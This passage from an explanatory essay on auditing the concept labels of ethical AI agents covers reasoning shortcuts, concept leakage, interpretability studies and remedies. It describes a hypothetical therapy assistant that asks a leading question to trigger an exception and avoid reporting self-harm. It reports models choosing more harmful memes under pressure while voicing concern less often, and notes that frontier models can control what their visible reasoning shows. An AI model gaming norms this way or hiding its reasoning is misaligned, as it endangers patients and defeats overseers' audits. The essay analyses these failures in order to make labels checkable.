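| Rules triggered | Privacy, harm | Privacy |
| Conflict | Harm defeats privacy | None |
| Conclusion | Report the risk | Protect the location |

Both derivations are valid. In the second, the rules also enforce the mistake. If another part of the agent proposed calling for help, GRACE's Guard would block the call because it would reveal the patient's location.

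Other errors don't change the outcome. If the model had missed that the location was sensitive, the harm rule would still have required a report. An auditor can find the labels that affect the outcome by flipping each one in turn and rerunning the rules. With five yes/no labels, this takes five reruns, or 32 runs to cover every combination. The auditor can then start by checking those labels against the original messages.

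Errors also accumulate across labels. If an agent uses five labels, each correct 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all five are correct in

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

or 77% of cases. This is close to the worst possible figure, which is 75%, for errors that never occur together. If the errors always occurred together, all five labels would be correct 95% of the time.

Real errors probably do cluster, because a message full of irony or hints is hard to label in every respect. Suppose 90% of messages are clear and 10% are hard, and errors are independent within each group:

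| Messages | Each label correct | All five correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clear (90%) | 99% | 95% |
| Hard (10%) | 59% | 7% |
| All | 95% | 86% |

The overall figure is better than 77%, but almost every hard message gets at least one wrong label. In therapy, hard messages may include those from patients who only hint at self-harm. A developer should therefore report accuracy on such messages separately, as well as the average.

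These percentages don't measure the accuracy of the decisions. An agent can mislabel a situation and still do the right thing, which makes the mislabelling harder to discover.

### Right decisions from wrong labels

A neuro-symbolic system combines a neural network that recognises concepts with explicit rules for reasoning about them. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews reasoning shortcuts, a fault in which such a system reaches correct decisions through wrongly recognised concepts.

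The main example in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) is a self-driving car with the rule "if there is a pedestrian or a red light, stop". Suppose the network learns only from whether the car was right to stop. If it labels every pedestrian as a red light, the car still stops every time it should, so nothing in the training corrects the label. More data doesn't necessarily help, because according to the paper, a network can have this fault and still classify even an exhaustive training set perfectly.

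Labeling pedestrians as "red light" becomes dangerous when the rules change. An ambulance that uses the same network and may pass red lights in an emergency will drive at pedestrians. A formal proof wouldn't reveal the problem. A developer could prove that the car always stops when the label "pedestrian" is present, but that guarantee doesn't protect people the network labels "red light".

A therapy assistant could develop the same fault. If a developer trains its recognition step only on whether the assistant was right to stay silent, the model could learn to label every private detail as a wish for silence, since the correct label would also keep the assistant quiet. The mistake matters once the developer adds the harm rule, which outranks privacy but not the patient's wishes. If a patient mentioned both a location and a plan for self-harm, the model would label the location as a wish for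 silence, and the assistant would not have to report the patient.

The theory of reasoning shortcuts covers networks trained without direct supervision on the concepts. A general language model's training data contains words like "wish" and "private" in many contexts, and Marconato and colleagues expect such training to help. But they also cite evidence that models prompted to produce both concepts and a program can reach correct answers with badly grounded concepts. It is still an open question whether language models have reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense.

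The most effective remedy is to have people label the concepts as well as the decisions, but this is expensive. Training on a second task can also teach the network to distinguish two concepts, as the ambulance's rules would for pedestrians and red lights. Cheaper methods, such as encouraging the network to be less certain, are less reliable. A correction like GRACE's would be useful training data because it states the reason as well as the right action.

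### Scores that contain more than their names suggest

A score for "harm is foreseeable" may also reflect information unrelated to harm. Researchers call this concept leakage and have studied it mainly in concept bottleneck models, which score an input on named concepts and then predict an answer from those scores. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that classifies photos of celebrities as male or female. Its score for "young" could also encode the name of a basketball team visible in the photo, because the name helps the model predict "male". Someone reading the explanation would then think that the person's age had influenced the prediction.

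*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the answer, c the yes/no labels, ĉ the scores and H the remaining uncertainty. In other words, leakage is how much the scores reveal about the answer beyond what the yes/no labels already reveal. An agent that passes only yes/no labels to its rules has no leakage by this definition, although its labels can still be wrong.

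Suppose a therapy assistant's model scores the same risk of self-harm as 0.9 when a patient writes formally and 0.7 when a patient uses slang. With a cutoff of 0.5, both patients get the self-harm risk label. A formula that weighs the scores may treat the patients differently, and the audit trail won't include their writing style. If a developer fits the formula to past decisions, as in Kwon and colleagues' regressions, the formula may even come to use such differences.

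*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) tested three remedies for leakage: training the concepts before the final task, adding unnamed concepts to absorb the extra information, and removing correlations between concepts. None prevented it completely. Scores for concepts irrelevant to the task still contained enough information to perform it well.

Debole and colleagues studied what happens when vision-language models, which process both images and text, replace experts as the source of concept labels. One test was to detect a red pill in computer-generated pictures. A bottleneck trained on a model's labels scored 0.96 on the final task, nearly as good as the 0.99 of one trained on expert labels. On a measure of concept accuracy, however, the first scored only 0.31 and the second 0.99. An auditor who checked only final accuracy could therefore badly misjudge the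 labels. The vision-language models were fairly small and are now old, so these figures are weak evidence of how well current models label text.

Expert labels didn't remove leakage either. The bottleneck trained on expert labels for the celebrity photos scored 0.41 on a leakage scale from 0 to 1. Debole and colleagues also suspect that a larger vocabulary can raise accuracy by carrying more information about the answer, even if some of its concepts are meaningless. So if decisions improve when a developer adds labels, that doesn't show that the new labels fill a real gap in the vocabulary.

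To test for leakage, an auditor can train one simple predictor on the scores and another on the rounded scores, then compare them. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) makes this comparison for models that identify birds. It also trains a predictor on the internal representations of one type of model. That predictor was more accurate than the one trained on the visible concept scores, by 5.3 percentage points in one setting and 16.3 in a harder one. The internal representations therefore held information about the species that the visible scores didn't.

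Rounding scores can discard useful information about uncertainty. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tries to reduce leakage while keeping this information. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes information about other concepts from information about the final answer. This distinction is useful to an auditor because a harm score that rises when a patient mentions being alone may reflect a real connection between being alone and harm, whereas one that rises when the patient uses slang probably doesn't.

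### Correct labels, avoided norms

An agent can also apply every label correctly, follow every rule and still defeat the purpose of a norm. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Benoît Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. Suppose an automated tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is running late. It waits at a stop to collect more passengers, becomes late and then speeds. The label "behind schedule" is accurate and the exception applies, but the tram caused the delay that triggered it.

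A therapy assistant could do something similar by asking a leading question. Suppose a patient has described a plan for self-harm but hasn't said whether they want anyone to intervene, so the assistant must report it. Before doing so, the assistant asks, "You wouldn't want me to bother anyone, would you?" The patient says no. The assistant now correctly records a wish against intervention, and the rules permit it to stay silent. An auditor has to read the earlier conversation as well as the final decision to notice the problem.

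Alcaraz's proposed solution treats an agent as responsible for an exception if another available action would have made the exception less likely. The agent learns first to avoid outright violations, then to avoid breaking a norm under an exception it brought about, and only later to maximise its reward. The most refined version lets the agent trigger an exception for a legitimate reason. For example, the tram may wait because a stop is unusually busy, if it can still make up the time without speeding.

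An agent that simply maximised its reward behaved correctly in one of six test cases, while the most refined version behaved correctly in all six. Each test had only a few possible states, and none involved a language model. In a conversation, it would be much harder to work out which other questions the assistant could have asked and how the patient would have answered.

### Can the model explain its own labels?

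The simplest way to investigate why a model chose a label is to ask it, but its explanation may not give the real reasons, and may include a concern in one setting but omit it in another.

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque et al., 2026) tested ten language models in a simulated market for internet memes. In each round, a model read about a news event, then chose a meme and a community to post it in. Some memes were harmful, such as those that mocked people with disabilities. Before acting, the model had to write down its beliefs, desires and intentions. These were only headings in its answer, so the models were not BDI agents. In the high-pressure version, a model could stay in the market only if it met a financial target.

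All ten models chose harmful memes more often under pressure, by about 15 percentage points on average. In nine of the ten, a smaller share of the harmful choices came with a stated concern about harm or risk. GPT-5.1 chose harmful memes 39% of the time without pressure and 61% with it, and the share of those choices that came with a stated concern fell from 100% to 43%.

The models could still recognise the harm. When asked to judge 92 of the memes in isolation, they called 81 harmful. In the market under pressure, they had mentioned harm for only 49 of the same memes. Part of this gap may exist because the models were asked directly about harm in one case and had to raise it unprompted in the other. The count of mentions also relied on a fixed list of words, so it could miss concerns phrased differently.

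Mentioning harm didn't make the models avoid it, either. When three of them advised a client instead of investing for themselves, they mentioned harm more often but also chose harmful memes more often.

This is a good reason to ask for labels in a separate query that leaves out the agent's goals. A model told to protect its market position may describe a meme differently from one asked only to classify it. The written beliefs can still be useful as data. Sakib and colleagues trained a small model on these records to decide whether to block a choice. It was 97.5% accurate on similar cases and 78% accurate on an outside test of hateful memes.

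Longer written reasoning doesn't solve the problem. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows.

### Can researchers look inside the model instead?

Interpretability researchers try to find the internal parts of a model that produce an answer. If they could identify a part that responds to harm, an auditor could check whether that part was active when the model applied the label "harm is foreseeable".

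Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) show in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* how easily such a check could go wrong. They studied 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using 227 pairs of short phrases that differed in only a word or two. Some pairs concerned morality, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others concerned etiquette, such as greeting or avoiding a party's host, or other non-moral standards, such as prudence.

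The researchers studied attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words. They ran a model on both phrases in a pair, copied one head's output from the run on the better phrase into the run on the worse one, and measured how far the verdict moved. They had already identified ten heads in each model that seemed to be moral. On the new pairs, these heads accounted for the same share of the effect in moral cases as in the other cases that call for a judgment (a ratio of 1.00). The heads do matter for moral verdicts, since removing them reduced the gap between the models' scores for acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37% to 39% on a separate set of moral scenarios, compared with 1% to 3% for random heads. But they seem to help with evaluation in general, so an auditor couldn't conclude from their activity that a model had recognized a moral issue.

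Another common method breaks a model's internal state into "features", each ideally representing one recognisable thing. The features that seemed moral mostly responded to the word "morally". In one small model, their average activity on moral prompts fell from 0.150 to 0.007 when the researchers replaced "morally" at the end of the prompt with "typically". Adding "morally" to neutral prompts raised it from 0.001 to 0.096. If an agent is prompted to identify what is "morally relevant", that wording might activate such features before the agent processes the patient's message.

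The models contained information about which kind of standard was involved. When asked, they favoured the same standard as human annotators 81% to 92% of the time. But this information had little influence on their verdicts. In seven of the eight models tested, removing it weakened the preference for the better act in moral pairs by only 2% to 11%.

A different study of 14 models is more encouraging. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for internal patterns that correspond to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They derived each pattern by comparing a model's average internal state on scenarios about one of these concerns with its average state on other scenarios. The patterns helped separate Reddit posts that people had labelled with different concerns, and adding a pattern to the model's internal state shifted its moral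 answers in predictable ways.

The two results are compatible, because a model can distinguish care from loyalty and still use much of the same machinery to judge both. An auditor, though, needs to know whether a pattern caused a particular label for a particular patient, and showing that the pattern can change answers doesn't establish that. Both methods also require access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

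### Ways to make labels checkable

Since nobody can yet reliably read the reason for a label from inside a model, developers have to make the labels themselves easier to test and correct. The main options are:

| Remedy | How it works | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive labels | The model supplies plain facts and rules infer the values | Writing the rules | Situations the rules don't cover |
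| Quoted evidence | The model quotes the words behind each label | Time to read the quotes | Quotes that don't support the label |
| Repeated labelling | Several models label the same message | More computing | Errors they share |
| Abstention | Low confidence triggers a question or a handover | Delays and staff time | Confident errors |
| Counterfactual tests | A tester changes one detail and checks the label | Writing and validating test cases | Situations nobody tested |
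| Human correction | A reviewer changes a label and reruns the rules | Reviewers' time | Labels nobody reviews |

Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from other tasks, not from language models in ethical agents.

*Explainable Moral Values* (Lazzari, De Giorgis and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test of descriptive labels. A language model wrote sentences and tagged parts of them with roles. In a sentence about a man taken to prison, for example, "the man" is the suspect. A symbolic reasoner then calculated how well the roles fitted the definitions of ten values and violations, such as fairness and harm, and a classifier used the results to choose one of the ten.

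The classifier was right up to 50% of the time using only the reasoner's results, and 62% when it also had information about the words in the sentence. The words alone gave at most 49%, so the symbolic step helped. However, no person had checked the answers it was scored against, which came from the examples used to generate each sentence. The most accurate classifier combined many decision trees, which makes it hard to interpret. Some roles in the system, such as "perpetrator", already contain a moral judgment. The design also has no "non-moral" category, so a sentence about the weather would still receive moral values.

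A method that takes less work is to have the model give a short quotation with each label and have a simple program check that the words appear in the message. This could have exposed the "armed attacker" that COMETH added to the story of the farmer, since there was nothing to quote. It wouldn't catch a label the model failed to apply. For serious risks, a developer could therefore require a quotation even when the model decides a label doesn't apply, such as the sentence that comes closest to suggesting self-harm. A reviewer could then spot a missed warning without reading the whole conversation. No study seems to have measured how many wrong ethical labels requiring quotations would catch.

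Repeated labelling works well if the errors are independent. If three models are each right 95% of the time, their majority label is right 99.3% of the time. Five majority labels are then all correct in 96% of cases, compared with 77% for five labels from a single model. But if all three models mislabel the same slang, the majority is no better than one model. Marconato and colleagues' method, bears, addresses this by training five to ten networks to recognise concepts in different ways while still reaching correct decisions. Where the networks disagree about a concept, its label is doubtful. The method made systems better at flagging badly learned concepts, but asking one language model the same question ten times wouldn't have the same effect.

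*An ML-BDI Reasoner to Support Crime Investigation in Digital Forensics* (Deconto, Teixeira and colleagues, 2026) gives a working example of abstention in a BDI agent. A conventional classifier estimates how many people were in a room from sensor data. If the classifier's confidence is high, the agent accepts the estimate. Otherwise, it uses hand-written rules or abstains, and it records the plan, the time, the classifier's confidence and the state of the sensors. The agent intervened about 210 times per run and was right in roughly 75% of those cases. The paper doesn't report separately how often the agent abstained or whether it was right to.

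A therapy assistant can't simply leave a question unanswered, as an investigator can with a question about a room, because abstaining also means staying silent. Its fallback has to be an action, such as asking the patient directly or alerting a person on duty. Confidence is also a poor guide to some errors, since Marconato and colleagues report that neuro-symbolic systems tend to be very confident even about concepts they have learned badly.

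Counterfactual tests can find such errors before an agent is used with patients. For "can't consent", a developer could write pairs of descriptions in which only the patient's understanding changes, or only the diagnosis. The label should depend on the understanding, not on the diagnosis. Such pairs have to be written carefully. Five annotators rated 242 of Liga and colleagues' phrase pairs without knowing the intended categories, and the researchers dropped 15 because the annotators didn't see the intended difference clearly enough. A developer can reuse the finished pairs with little effort after every change of model or prompt.

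Human correction is the most direct remedy, and it is easy in a symbolic design because the program can rerun its rules on the corrected label. It works less well in a system with leaky scores, because scores the reviewer didn't correct may also contain the wrong information. Reviewers can save time by starting with labels whose correction would change the decision, or on which several models disagree. Marconato and colleagues cite experiments in which asking people about the most uncertain concepts reduced the labelling needed.

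Correcting a label fixes one decision but not the model that produced it. Some concept bottleneck models can reapply past corrections to new cases, according to Debole and colleagues. The system has to recognise which new cases are similar enough to the corrected ones, and it can get that wrong too.
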